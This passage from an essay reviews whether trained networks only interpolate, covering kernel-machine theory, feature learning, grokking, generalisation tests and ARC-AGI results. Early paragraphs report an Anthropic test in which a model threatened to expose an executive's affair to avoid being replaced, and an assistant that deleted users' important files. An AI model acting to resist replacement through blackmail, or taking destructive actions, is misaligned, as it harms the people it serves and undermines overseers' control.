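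People take about twenty years to develop this ability. At around four or five, children begin to understand that others have minds, to remember sequences of past events and to imagine future ones. In adolescence, they begin to make complex plans, with sub-plans and alternatives in case something goes wrong. In both periods the brain rapidly adds myelin, the insulation around long nerve fibres, including those that connect the sensory areas at the back of the brain with the planning areas at the front. Mumford compares a language model to the back of the brain, which holds a lot of knowledge about the world but does not plan.

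Mumford proposes connecting one language model to several agent modules, each with its own place of work. He calls this a Shesha architecture, after a many-headed serpent in Hindu mythology. Each module would start as an apprentice, learn the jobs and personalities of its co-workers, and remember its mistakes. He doubts that deep learning alone is suited to forming plans, but suggests that JEPA, a predictive design from AI researcher Yann LeCun, might be. He expects training data to be the biggest obstacle, because social situations are much harder to simulate than games, and he wonders whether novels could help.

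Some of his evidence comes from AI agents that made bad decisions. In one Anthropic experiment, a model ran an office vending machine. An employee jokingly asked it for a tungsten cube. The model took this as a sign of general demand, bought a large stock of cubes and ran out of money when they didn't sell. OpenClaw, a personal assistant program with access to its users' devices, sometimes deleted important files or answered emails in the wrong tone.

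These failures show poor social judgement, but they are weaker evidence that a planning module is missing, because a system without one could learn from the same mistakes if it had a good memory and better training. The comparison with the brain is also inconclusive, because a computer might not need a separate part for planning even if the brain does. Mumford also writes that language models have not yet made decisions that affect the real world, but his own examples show them making such decisions badly.

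Another of his examples bears on Jaeger's argument. Anthropic had a model work as an office assistant and planted emails revealing that the company's chief executive was having an affair. When the model learned that the company planned to replace it, it threatened to expose the affair. The model did not maintain itself in Jaeger's sense, yet it acted to avoid being replaced. Jaeger could reasonably attribute this to its instructions and to the human writing it was trained on. Even so, resistance to being switched off can't serve as a test of whether a system has goals of its own.

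### Which failures the claims predict

If the claim about time and feedback is right, a controller that sees only the present moment should fail when the right action depends on what happened earlier, and it should improve if it can carry a state forward. OpenAI's model did much better on the ARC-AGI-3 games when the harness kept its reasoning between moves, which fits this prediction. But the saved reasoning was text in a computer's memory, so the result doesn't support the stronger claim that an agent needs continuous time or a body.

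If the stronger claim is right, the system will keep struggling with fast physical tasks however much data it has. Mumford observes that robots still can't match a toddler who picks up everything in a living room. But robots also have far less training data than language models, which could also explain the gap. A fairer test would give recurrent and feedforward controllers the same experience and the same amount of computation, then compare them on tasks longer than any in training. The dispute over whether the governor's arms represent speed has no such test, because both sides expect the arms to move the same way.

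Jaeger also predicts that algorithms should do well on tightly defined problems, including long mathematical proofs, so recent successes in mathematics are consistent with the theory. They should do badly when a problem is ambiguous, when it has to be completely reframed, or when nobody has specified the goal. GPT-6 Astra's efficient play in games without instructions is some evidence against this, since the model had to discover each game's goal. Jaeger could fairly reply that a designer had put a definite goal there to find. Open-ended work would be a harder test, such as running a small organisation for a year in which its purpose has to change.

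If a system passed that test too, Jaeger could still call it mimicry, because the system would not have made itself. No result of this kind could refute the claim that only self-producing systems have goals of their own, so the claim gives no reason to expect that other systems will remain unable to do a particular task.

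## Does the kernel formula limit what a network can learn?

The claim that trained networks only interpolate is based on a theorem, so mathematics can settle part of the dispute. The theorem's kernel form, which applies to both recurrent and feedforward networks, rules out very little. A network can have this form and still follow exact rules or give correct answers far from the data. What it can learn depends on its measure of similarity, which training changes.

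### Coefficients that depend on the input

The coefficients and offset in *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine* vary with the new input, unlike those of an ordinary kernel machine. If the coefficients can vary freely enough, a sum over training examples can represent any function. For any function f and a kernel K that is never zero, such as the Gaussian, a single training example x₁ with the coefficient a₁(x) = f(x)/K(x, x₁) is enough, because a₁(x)K(x, x₁) then equals f(x) everywhere. Domingos's coefficients are not arbitrary, because they come from the network's errors during training. But any limit on what the network can learn has to come from how those errors and gradients behave, not from the fact that the result can be written as a sum over examples.

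A model with one weight, w, shows how the coefficients vary with the input. It takes a whole number n and outputs wⁿ. Its only training example is n = 1 with the correct answer 2, and training moves w smoothly from 0 toward 2. The tangent kernel between a new input n and the training example is nwⁿ⁻¹. For n = 1 this is always 1. For n = 10 it is 10w⁹, which is close to zero early in training and above 5,000 at the end. The answer for n = 10 therefore comes almost entirely from the last part of training, when the remaining error is small. If training stops when w reaches 1.9, the example's coefficient is about 1.27 for n = 1 and 0.42 for n = 10.

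Domingos also gives a version that makes every coefficient a constant −1 by moving the errors inside the kernel. But a kernel has to be symmetric, and the new similarity score changes when its two inputs are swapped because it includes the error on only one of them.

Bell, Geyer and colleagues (2023), in *An Exact Kernel Equivalence for Finite Classification Models*, found conditions under which a trained classifier is a true kernel machine. They also dropped the assumption of tiny steps. Within each training step, they keep the gradients of the training examples fixed, as the algorithm does, and average the new input's gradient along the straight line that the weights travel. The result matches the network exactly, but it is a separate kernel machine for every training step. Merging them into one requires two conditions:

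- The untrained network has to give the same output for every input. Bell and colleagues arranged this by starting the last layer's weights at zero.
- The slope of the loss with respect to the output has to stay constant during training. This holds if the network outputs the log-probability of each class and the loss is minus the log-probability of the right class, because the slope is then always −1.

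The second condition depends partly on how the formula groups its terms. The network's errors still shrink as it learns, but the shrinkage now appears in the kernel, because the gradient of a log-probability shrinks as the probability approaches 1. Bell and colleagues therefore found that the kernel carries nearly all the information the network uses. Their result restores the standard form of a kernel machine, but nobody can write down the kernel without first training the network.

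Their experiments also weaken the idea that a network's competence must fade with distance from its data. On a small problem with three clusters of points, the kernel values had no simple relation to ordinary distance, and in most directions predictions became more confident farther from the training points. By contrast, the output of the Gaussian machine that learned x² fell to zero far from its data. Confident predictions can still be wrong, so this may only be a different way to fail, but it shows that the kernel form doesn't force the output to fall to zero.

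### A kernel machine that extrapolates

Take the one-weight model f(x) = wx again, now with w starting at 0 and the single training pair (1, 2). Gradient descent brings w to 2. Because the tangent kernel of this model, x × x′, never changes, the trained model is an ordinary kernel machine with one example and one fixed coefficient:

f(x) = 2 × K(x, 1) = 2 × (x × 1)

At x = 100 it gives 200. The convex hull of the training data is the single point 1, so by the hull test this is extrapolation far outside the training data. The extrapolation works because this kernel grows with distance instead of shrinking.

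The answer is right only if the true rule is a straight line through zero. The rule y = 2x² also passes through (1, 2), but its value at 100 is 20,000. The assumption of a straight line comes from the choice of model, and the kernel formula doesn't show whether that assumption suits the task.

The model wⁿ extrapolates too. Once w reaches 2, it gives 1,024 for n = 10, although it was trained only on n = 1. It is also a very small recurrent network, with the rule new state = w × old state. The theorem applies to it just as it does to a feedforward network. It also applies to large recurrent networks, continuous-time networks and learned models of the world, if their output changes smoothly with the weights and they are trained by gradient descent. If the formula proved that feedforward networks cannot become generally intelligent, it would prove the same about most of the systems critics propose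 instead. Beer's circle-catching agent falls outside the theorem only because an evolutionary algorithm set its connections.

Architecture still matters because it shapes the kernel. A feedforward version of wⁿ could have ten separate weights, one for each multiplication. Training on n = 1 would then change only the first weight, so the model would learn nothing about n = 10. The recurrent version extrapolates because all ten steps share a weight. A critic can argue from this that recurrent networks learn better measures of similarity for tasks that unfold in time, but that claim is about particular kernels and needs evidence from particular tasks.

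### Fixed kernels and learned kernels

How much the kernel changes during training depends partly on the scale of the network's output. One example is the prediction α(uv − 1)x, where u and v are weights that start at 1 and α is a constant that the designer chooses. To predict 2 at x = 1 with α = 1, training has to raise uv from 1 to 3, which triples the tangent kernel. With α = 100, it only has to raise uv to 1.02, and the kernel grows by 2%. *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming* (Chizat, Oyallon and Bach, 2018) proves more generally that when the scale is large, the weights hardly move and the network behaves like a linear model with its initial kernel. This is called the lazy regime, and very wide networks can enter it too, because each of their weights has to move very little. In the rich, or feature-learning, regime, the internal representations adapt instead. *Statistical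 Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) describes the kernel in this regime as evolving toward the function that the network has to learn.

Researchers test which regime ordinary networks are in by comparing a network with a copy whose kernel is fixed at initialization. Samarin, Roth and Belius (2020) ran such comparisons on image classifiers and collected earlier ones in *On the Empirical Neural Tangent Kernel of Standard Finite-Width Convolutional Neural Network Architectures*. MNIST is a set of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10 is a set of small photographs in ten classes.

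| Network and task | Accuracy after normal training | Accuracy with a fixed kernel |
|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST | 99.2% | 93.2% |
| LeNet made 60 times wider, MNIST | 99.4% | 98.9% |
| LeNet, CIFAR-10 | 62.5% | 42.3% |
| LeNet made 60 times wider, CIFAR-10 | 78.8% | 65.6% |
| AlexNet, ten kinds of snake | 53.8% | 35.2% |
| Widened ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 91.0% | 56.7% |
| 21-layer convolutional network, CIFAR-10 | 83.3% | 77.1% |

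The gap is small when the task is easy and the network very wide, and large otherwise. The last row, from *On Exact Computation with an Infinitely Wide Neural Net* (Arora, Du and colleagues, 2019), uses the kernel of an infinitely wide network and shows that a good fixed kernel can come fairly close. The larger gaps somewhat overstate the value of feature learning, because many of the fixed-kernel models could not even fit their training data. LeNet's fixed-kernel copy got only 42.9% of its CIFAR-10 training images right. Chizat and colleagues point out that other methods with fixed image features reach 82% to 84% on CIFAR-10, far above the fixed-kernel ResNet but still below the ordinary one.

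Comparing how fast the models improve with data avoids some of these problems. In *Limitations of the NTK for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, Vyas, Bansal and Nakkiran (2022) trained models to tell dogs from horses and fitted a power law to how each model's error fell with more data. The exponent was 0.307 for the network, 0.213 for its infinite-width kernel and 0.185 for its own initial kernel. To halve its error, the network would need about 10 times as much data, the infinite-width kernel about 26 times as much and the initial kernel about 42 times as much. The difference is much greater for some tasks. Sutherland cites a proof that fixed-kernel methods need a number of examples that grows roughly exponentially with the neuron's number of inputs to learn a single ReLU neuron, while gradient descent on the neuron itself needs only polynomially many.

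These results count against Domingos's view that gradient descent merely selects among features the designer fixed in advance. If that were all it did, freezing the kernel at the start should barely increase the error. Most of the useful change in the kernel can come early in training. Fort, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020), in *Deep learning versus kernel learning*, trained networks normally at first, then froze the kernel and finished training. A kernel frozen after only three or four passes through the data had at most a third of the initial kernel's error. One frozen after 30 to 90 of the usual 200 passes did about as well as the full network.

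Domingos's picture fits the later part of training better. Once a network has learned a good kernel, it can do most of the remaining learning by combining examples with that kernel. *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (2026) applies the same idea to models already trained on a great deal of text. If a penalty keeps the weights near their pretrained values, a fixed tangent kernel approximates the fine-tuned model well enough to predict its performance. But the pretrained model's kernel was shaped by earlier learning, so it is very different from the fixed kernel of an untrained network.

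### Learning "same" and "different"

A task from developmental psychology shows what a learned kernel can add. In 1999, Gary Marcus and colleagues reported that seven-month-old infants could tell "same" patterns from "different" ones on a task that neural networks failed. In *Learning richness modulates equality reasoning in neural networks*, Tong and Pehlevan (2025) trained a small network to judge whether two random vectors, which they call symbols, were identical. They then tested it on symbols it had never seen.

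Four neurons are enough for a good solution. If S₁ and S₂ are the sums of the numbers in each symbol, the neurons can compute

|S₁ + S₂| − ρ|S₁ − S₂|

and answer "same" when the result is positive. With ρ = 10, two identical symbols that each sum to 3 give 6. Symbols that sum to 3 and 2 give 5 − 10 = −5, so the answer is "different". The solution fails when two different symbols happen to have nearly equal sums, but a larger ρ makes this rarer. None of it depends on which symbols were in the training set.

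Tong and Pehlevan varied how much the network's representations could change. In the rich regime, training found weights with the structure of this solution, and the network learned from few symbols, regardless of their length. In the lazy regime, the same architecture could also learn the task, but it needed far more symbols, a number that grows at worst with the square of their length. The kernel formula describes both networks, so it can't explain why one of them learned the concept from so many fewer symbols.

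The new symbols in this test came from the same random source as the old ones, so they were only modestly novel. But Marcus thought such networks could not handle this kind of novelty.

### Kernel machines that learn features

If the advantage of neural networks comes from learning a kernel, an ordinary kernel machine should improve when it can learn one too. Radhakrishnan, Beaglehole and colleagues (2022) built such a machine in *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines*. It uses the average gradient outer product, a table of how strongly a model's predictions respond to each direction in the input. To compute the table, they take the gradient of the prediction with respect to the input at each training example, multiply every pair of its entries and average the results over the examples. For the predictor 3x₁, which ignores a second input x₂, the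 gradient is always (3, 0), so the table has 9 where x₁ is paired with itself and zeros elsewhere.

The resulting algorithm, a recursive feature machine, repeats a short loop:

1. Fit a kernel machine to the training data.
2. Compute the average gradient outer product of its predictions.
3. Use that table, or a power of it, to stretch the input directions that matter and shrink those that don't, then return to step 1.

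Under the Gaussian kernel, the points (0, 0) and (0, 100) have a similarity of practically zero. If the algorithm learns that x₂ is irrelevant and gives it no weight, their similarity becomes 1. The machine can then answer correctly at any distance from the data along x₂, but not along x₁. In the x² example, the only input is relevant, so rescaling it changes the width of the Gaussian but still leaves the prediction near zero far from the data.

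Radhakrishnan and colleagues proposed that neural networks learn features in much the same way. In four tasks on photographs of faces, the pattern of weights in the first layer correlated at 0.97 or higher with the average gradient outer product. Across 121 tasks with tabular data, the median correlation exceeded 0.85 after training. The exact mechanism is still unsettled, and *The Features at Convergence Theorem* (2025) derives an alternative account from first principles. *Average Gradient Outer Product in kernel regression provably recovers the central subspace* (2026) gives the algorithm theoretical support by showing that, for functions that depend on only a few directions in the input, even a poor first fit can reveal those directions.

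Recursive feature machines achieved the best results known at the time on two benchmarks with more than 150 tabular datasets. They don't match neural networks everywhere. They fall behind on mathematical tasks with corrupted data, and *K-Inverse-RFM* (2026) modifies the algorithm to close that gap. But kernel machines can learn representations as well as compare examples, which makes the contrast with neural networks much less clear.

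A network can also learn the wrong features. Radhakrishnan and colleagues trained a network to recognise lipstick in photographs with 90.79% accuracy. Replacing the lips in every test photograph with one person's lips lowered accuracy by only 3.66 percentage points, while replacing the eyes lowered it by 27.22 points. The network had learned features that were correlated with lipstick in its training data, and it would presumably fail on people who wear lipstick but lack those features. Feature learning amplifies whatever predicts the answer in the training set, so it can cause the brittleness that critics describe as easily as it can remove it.

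### Grokking modular addition

The clearest case of a kernel machine learning an exact rule is clock arithmetic. In addition modulo 12, 9 + 5 is 2, because counting starts again after 12. In *Emergence in non-neural models*, Mallinar, Beaglehole and colleagues (2024) used the modulus 61, which gives 61 × 61 = 3,721 possible sums. They trained the model on a random subset of these sums and tested it on the rest. Each number is given to the model as a row of 61 positions, with a 1 in one position and 0s elsewhere, so nothing in the input shows that 6 comes after 5.

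An ordinary measure of similarity is misleading here. Suppose the model has to work out 9 + 5. The most similar training pairs share one of its numbers, such as 9 + 4 or 8 + 5. But two pairs that share exactly one number always have different sums, so all of these close neighbours have the wrong answer.

Neural networks can learn this kind of task by grokking, in which test accuracy jumps from near zero to 100% long after the network has fitted the training pairs. Mallinar and colleagues reproduced this in a recursive feature machine, which has no neurons and doesn't use gradient descent. The machine fitted its training pairs perfectly in every round, but for the first eight rounds its accuracy on test pairs stayed near zero and its test loss barely changed. In a typical run, the loss began to fall around the tenth round, and accuracy reached 100% a few rounds later.

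The sudden jump is not an artefact of harsh scoring, which is how Schaeffer and colleagues explained many emergent abilities, because the test loss was also flat at first, even for the correct answer alone. The feature table, however, changed steadily from the start, developing stripes as its entries came to depend only on the difference between two numbers.

Those stripes are useful because two sums, a + b and c + d, are equal exactly when a − d = c − b. For example, 3 + 8 equals 5 + 6, and both 3 − 6 and 5 − 8 equal −3. A kernel built on such differences can therefore recognise pairs with the same sum even when they have no number in common.

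Mallinar and colleagues give theoretical evidence that the finished machine carries out a known algorithm, which earlier researchers had found in neural networks trained on the same task. It works with angles, and a clock with 12 hours is enough to show the steps:

1. Turn each number into an angle. On the clock, 9 is 270° and 5 is 150°.
2. Add the angles by multiplying their sines and cosines, using the identity cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B and its counterpart for the sine. The total is 420°, the same direction as 60°.
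3. Score each possible answer c, with angle C, by cos(A + B − C). The answer 2, at 60°, scores 1, while 1 and 3 score 0.87.
4. Repeat with angles that go round the circle two, three or more times as fast, and add up the scores. The right answer scores 1 every time, and the scores of the others largely cancel.

Whether this counts as interpolation depends on the meaning of the word. In the original coding, every test pair lies outside the convex hull of the training pairs, because no string of zeros and ones is an average of other such strings. Chollet could reasonably reply that the machine found a surface, here made of circles, on which the task is smooth, and then interpolated along it. But calling this interpolation no longer identifies a weakness, because the machine gives exact answers on every pair in the table, including those whose nearest neighbours in the original coding all had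 the wrong sum.

The experiment is small. It has only 3,721 possible inputs, and training on a random part of the table leaves out few numbers, if any. The delay before the jump also depends on the details of training. *The Geometric Structure of Models Learning Sparse Data* (2026) reports an addition to the training loss that makes networks grok significantly sooner. A machine that finds the rule for clock arithmetic may fail to find the rule in another task, as the odd-and-even networks did after small changes to their design.

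### Attention as a kernel over the prompt

A transformer also contains a kernel of a different kind, which compares parts of its current input with one another. In an attention layer, each token produces a query, a key and a value, which are all lists of numbers. The layer compares the current token's query q with the key kᵢ of each available token and averages their values vᵢ. Leaving aside a scaling factor, the output is

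Σᵢ K(q, kᵢ)vᵢ / Σᵢ K(q, kᵢ), where K(q, k) = exp(q · k)

Statisticians call this kernel smoothing. It predicts an unknown value by averaging known ones, with more weight on those whose keys are similar to the query. The examples it averages are tokens in the prompt, which may not have appeared in the training data.

*Test-time regression* (Wang, Shi and Fox, 2025) treats attention and several of its alternatives as ways of solving a small regression problem each time the model runs. The keys are the inputs, the values are the target outputs, and the layer fits a function from one to the other. Suppose a prompt contains the pairs 1 → 2, 2 → 4 and 3 → 6, the layer uses these numbers directly as keys and values, and the query is 10.

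| Type of layer | Calculation | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Standard attention | Average of 2, 4 and 6, with nearly all the weight on 6 | About 6 |
| Linear attention | (1×2 + 2×4 + 3×6) × 10 | 280 |
| Least-squares layer | 28 ÷ (1² + 2² + 3²) × 10 | 20 |

Standard attention can't give an answer above 6, because it takes an average, and an average never exceeds its largest member. So the objection that networks only interpolate is correct for a single attention step. Linear attention, a variant that needs less compute, leaves out the division by 14 that the full least-squares solution requires. Wang and colleagues show that it therefore doesn't account for how the keys relate to one another, which makes it a poor memory unless the keys are suitably independent.

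The limit on one attention step doesn't apply to the whole transformer. If earlier layers compute the ratio of each pair, all three values are 2, and so is their average. A later layer can then multiply that by 10 to get 20. A weighted average is therefore only a mild restriction when later layers use the result for further computation, though it is a severe one when the values are final answers.

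This gives a more precise account of in-context learning, in which a model picks up a task from examples in its prompt without changing its weights. Training sets the weights that produce queries, keys and values, and so determines what counts as similar, while the prompt supplies the examples. If a user invents a word, defines it and asks about it two sentences later, attention can retrieve the definition even though no training example contained it. Domingos's formula still applies, since the prompt is part of the input x, but the training examples that matter most for this answer may be ones that taught the model to look up definitions, and these need not share any words with the prompt.

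## Do trained models succeed on problems unlike their training data?

The kernel formula doesn't show how far from its training examples a network can still be right, so answering the question requires experiments. Those experiments need a measure of how far a new problem is from the training data. Researchers disagree about that measure even for handwritten digits, and they have no agreed measure for a problem like the Riemann hypothesis.

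### Inside or outside the convex hull

The hull test is at least exact, but few inputs pass it in high dimensions, because a point inside the hull must lie between the smallest and largest training values on every coordinate. If 100 training points and a new point have random, independent coordinates, the new point has a 99/101 chance, or 98%, of falling within that range on one coordinate. For all 784 coordinates, the number of pixels in a digit image, the chance is 99/101 to the power of 784, or about one in six million. The chance of being inside the hull is lower still, because the hull is much smaller than the box these ranges define.

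Adding training data is a slow way to bring new points inside the hull. Balestriero and colleagues cite a theorem about points spread evenly through a ball in d dimensions. When d is large, a new point almost certainly falls inside the hull if there are many more than 2^(d/2)/d training points, and almost certainly falls outside if there are many fewer. That threshold is about 670,000 points in 50 dimensions and 11 trillion in 100.

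Images are not spread evenly, but even if they lie on a low-dimensional surface, new images can still fall outside the training hull. Balestriero and colleagues tried the extreme case, a single curve that winds through d dimensions, and found that the number of training points needed to keep new points inside the hull still grew exponentially with d. That number depends on the dimension of the smallest flat space that contains the data, and a winding curve can span many dimensions. They also cut larger and larger patches from the centre of real photographs and digits. The share of test patches inside the training hull fell almost to zero long before the patch covered the whole image.

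They also tested ResNet-18, a trained image classifier that represents each picture as 512 numbers just before its final decision. When they kept 10 of those numbers at random, 90% of the test photographs from ImageNet, a large image collection, fell inside the training hull. The share dropped to 26% with 20 numbers and 1% with 30. They concluded that successful networks extrapolate nearly all the time, so being outside the hull is a poor sign that an answer will be wrong.

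Bonnasse-Gahot accepted the geometric argument but thought it had been applied to the wrong space. He trained small classifiers whose last hidden layer had 128 neurons, then trained a second network to compress those 128 activations into a few numbers and reconstruct them. Four or eight numbers were enough to preserve the classifier's accuracy, and better classifiers needed fewer. In this low-dimensional space, nearly all test images fell inside the convex hull of the training images.

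With a bottleneck of 16 numbers, only about half of the images did, so he could compare images inside the hull with images outside it. Whether an image lay inside the hull did not reliably predict errors. Distance to the nearest training example was a much better predictor, and images close to the training data were more likely to be classified correctly even if they lay outside the hull, as Chollet's local generalisation predicts. In *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, Freeborn (2026) judges that both sides are probably right, because they mean different things by interpolation.

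Both sets of experiments can show that the hull is a poor measure of how much a test image differs from the training images. But because the test images came from the same source as the training images, the experiments can't show how a network handles a new kind of problem. To test that, researchers have to control the training data and deliberately leave some kinds of problems out.

### Tests with known training data

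Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni tested this in *Generalization without Systematicity* (2018), using a small artificial language of commands. "Walk twice" means WALK WALK, and longer commands combine verbs, directions and repetitions. Recurrent networks trained on a random four-fifths of the commands got more than 99% of the rest right. Lake and Baroni then trained networks on every kind of command for the other verbs, but on "jump" only by itself. The best network got 1.2% of the new commands, such as "jump twice", right, even though these networks had the feedback connections that critics of feedforward systems ask for.

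Lake and Baroni returned to the problem in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network* (2023), using an ordinary transformer but changing how it was trained. Each practice problem gave words new meanings and showed a few examples of their use, so memorising any one meaning didn't help. The network scored at least 99.78% on the "jump" test and two like it, but it still failed on commands that required longer outputs than any in training. So the original failure came largely from what the training rewarded, and the new training helped only with the kind of novelty it included.

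Arithmetic is a stricter test because the exact rule is known and problems can grow without limit. *Faith and Fate* (Dziri, Lu and colleagues, 2023) found that GPT-4 multiplied two three-digit numbers correctly 59% of the time and two four-digit numbers 4% of the time. When the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on nearly every multiplication up to a certain size, it became almost perfect at that size but scored close to zero on larger numbers. Answers were more likely to be right when the intermediate calculations had also appeared in training, which suggests that the model was combining calculations it had memorized.

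Testing a model on sums longer than any in its training data can help show whether it has learned a rule for carrying or is interpolating. In *Transformers Can Do Arithmetic with the Right Embeddings*, McLeish, Bansal and colleagues (2024) trained transformers to add numbers of up to 20 digits and tested them on 100-digit numbers. The best model reached 99% accuracy on the longer sums. The main change was to label each digit with its place in its number, so that the network could line up units with units and tens with tens.

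A 100-digit sum is far outside a training set of 20-digit sums, and nearly perfect accuracy there requires something that works like the carrying rule. But the researchers knew the rule when they chose the labels, much as a person chose the kernel that recovered x² exactly. *Transformers Can Achieve Length Generalization But Not Robustly* (Zhou and colleagues, 2024) reports similar success at two and a half times the training length, but the outcome varied a great deal with the random starting weights and the order of the data. As with the odd-and-even networks, training can find such a rule but doesn't do so reliably.

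### Chain of thought outside its training distribution

Writing out intermediate steps should help models solve new problems, since each step can be familiar even when the whole problem is new. Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* They trained small language models from scratch on strings of letters and two operations. One operation replaces each letter with the one 13 places later in the alphabet, and the other moves every letter one position along the string. The models learned to apply two operations in a row and to write the intermediate string.

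When Zhao and colleagues trained models on three of the four possible pairs of operations and tested them on the fourth, accuracy was 0.01%, compared with 100% on combinations seen in training. Sometimes a model wrote the wrong steps and still reached the right answer. This can happen because replacing letters and shifting them gives the same result in either order, so a model could follow the order it had practised. Training on a few examples of the missing combination fixed the failure, which the researchers took as a sign that the model had extended its coverage rather than learned to reason.

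The software engineer Sean Goedecke objected that these models were tiny and that the task left little room for what reasoning models do, such as trying an approach and abandoning it. A simpler explanation for the 0.01% is that training, with only two operations and three pairs to practise, never rewarded the models for learning to combine operations in general. Lake and Baroni's second study suggests that the same kind of network can learn this when its training is varied enough. The result is good evidence that a chain of thought by itself adds no ability to combine steps, but weak evidence about models trained on millions of different problems.

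*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple, 2025) tested reasoning models on puzzles that included the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of discs between three pegs, one disc at a time, and may never put a larger disc on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n discs takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so adding discs makes the puzzle longer without changing its rules. The leading reasoning models of early 2025 solved small towers and failed completely at around ten discs. Giving them the solution procedure in the prompt made little difference. As the puzzles approached the size at which the models failed, the models also began to write less reasoning, although they had room for more.

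In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Alex Lawsen replied that flaws in the test caused part of the collapse. A 15-disc tower takes 32,767 moves, and writing them out exceeds the length limit on the models' answers. Some versions of a river-crossing puzzle had no solution, and the scoring counted them as failures. These are real faults, but they don't explain the failures at ten discs, where the 1,023 moves would have fitted within the limit. Occasional wrong moves might explain those failures. A model that gets each move right 99% of the time would finish a ten-disc tower without a mistake about once in 29,000 attempts, and at 99.9% it would succeed more than a third of the time.

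Meyerson and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, later got past this limit by asking a small language model for one move at a time and having several runs vote on each move. The system completed a 20-disc Tower of Hanoi, which takes 1,048,575 moves. The prompt supplied the strategy, so the experiment tested whether the model could carry out a long procedure, not whether it could discover one. Still, the result shows that a model can fail on long problems because its individual steps are unreliable, so such a failure doesn't prove that the model lacks the rule.

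### Chollet's puzzles

All these tests have a known rule that a developer could train a model for once the paper is out. Chollet designed the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, released in 2019 and now called ARC-AGI-1, to prevent this. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, usually three, in which a hidden rule turns the first grid into the second. The rule might be to fill in every closed shape, or to move each object until it touches a wall. The solver has to work out the rule and draw the output for a new grid, and has two attempts to get every cell correct.

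Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) explain in *ARC Prize 2025* that every puzzle follows a different logic, so that nobody should be able to prepare for one in advance. The puzzles assume only what children know by about the age of four, such as what an object is and how to count. Two people who tried the original private set scored 97% and 98%.

The benchmark remained difficult for AI systems for five years. The winner of the first public contest, in 2020, solved about 20% of the private puzzles by searching through combinations of hand-written operations, and GPT-3 solved none. In late 2024, the best prize-winning entry reached 53.5%. That December, OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7%, or 87.5% with far more computation. Three months later, ARC Prize announced a harder version, ARC-AGI-2. The publicly released o3 solved under 3% of it, although every puzzle had been solved by at least two ordinary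 people. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues, 2026) compares 82 approaches across the versions of ARC and reports this kind of drop as its central finding.

Chollet's theory predicts this drop. If o3 had learned to find rules in general, its score should not have fallen so far on a new set of puzzles in the same format.

| Date | System | Puzzles | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
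| 2020 | Search over hand-written operations | ARC-AGI-1, private | about 20% |
| November 2024 | Best prize-winning entry | ARC-AGI-1, private | 53.5% |
| December 2024 | OpenAI's o3, preview version | ARC-AGI-1, semi-private | 75.7% |
| November 2025 | NVARC, contest winner | ARC-AGI-2, private | 24.03% |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 in a harness by the company Poetiq | ARC-AGI-2, public | 75% |
| December 2026 | Yi-Chia Chen, contest winner | ARC-AGI-2, private | 91.25% |

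### How the winning score rose

The 2025 winners, a team from NVIDIA called NVARC, used language models to generate many new puzzles in the style of ARC and trained on those. According to NVIDIA, the final models then needed only to recognise and adapt patterns instead of searching for whole programs. The added puzzles were an attempt to cover the surface more densely, which is what an interpolator would need.

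The other method is test-time training, which changes the network's weights for each puzzle. In a typical version, the system takes the two or three example pairs, makes extra copies by rotating the grids and swapping their colours, and briefly runs gradient descent on these. It then predicts the output for the test grid and discards the weight changes. In the kernel formula, this adds the puzzle's own examples, which are close to the test grid, to the sum. Chollet exempts such systems from his criticism of frozen networks.

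Entries that leave out either the examples or the earlier training give some idea of how much each contributed to the ability. CompressARC, which Chollet and colleagues describe, has only 76,000 parameters and starts from random weights, with no earlier training. It is given a single puzzle and searches for the network that gives the shortest description of that puzzle. It solves 20% of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation puzzles and 4% of ARC-AGI-2. In *ARC Is a Vision Problem*, Hu, Cy and colleagues (2026) trained an image network only on ARC data and reached 60.4% on ARC-AGI-1 with test-time training.

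Gradient descent can therefore find some rules from two or three examples, without training on similar puzzles. But the designers supplied part of the solution by building networks suited to grids. Modest scores are also possible without neural networks. Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* describes a system that instead searches for short programs, and solves 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles with 30 seconds of CPU time each.

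Commercial models improved through what ARC Prize (2025) calls refinement loops, in which a system proposes a solution, tests it and revises it. Example pairs make this possible because any rule that fails on them must be wrong. Berman, in *How I got the highest score on ARC-AGI again*, used a language model to write candidate rules in plain English, had another copy of the model apply them to the examples, and used the best ones to generate new rules. According to Chollet and colleagues, Poetiq's loop raised Gemini 3 Pro's score from 31% to 54% and its cost per puzzle from $0.81 to $31. By the end of December 2025, The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* (2025) reported a score of 75% on the public puzzles with GPT-5.2, for less than $8 per puzzle.

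Contest entries can't spend that much. According to *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* (2026), an entry has at most 12 hours to attempt 240 hidden puzzles on four NVIDIA L4 chips, without an internet connection. In that time, a mid-sized open model can write about 62,000 tokens per test grid, enough for only one long chain of thought. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition* set a target of 85% within these limits and promised the grand prize to the top score, since 2026 was the benchmark's last year in the contest.

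Four teams passed 85%. Chen, who competed as Fields Model, won with 91.25% (Faisal, *ARC Prize 2026*, 2026; EconoTimes, *Chen's ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test*, 2026). Faisal credits the year's gains to symbolic reasoning and adaptation during the test.

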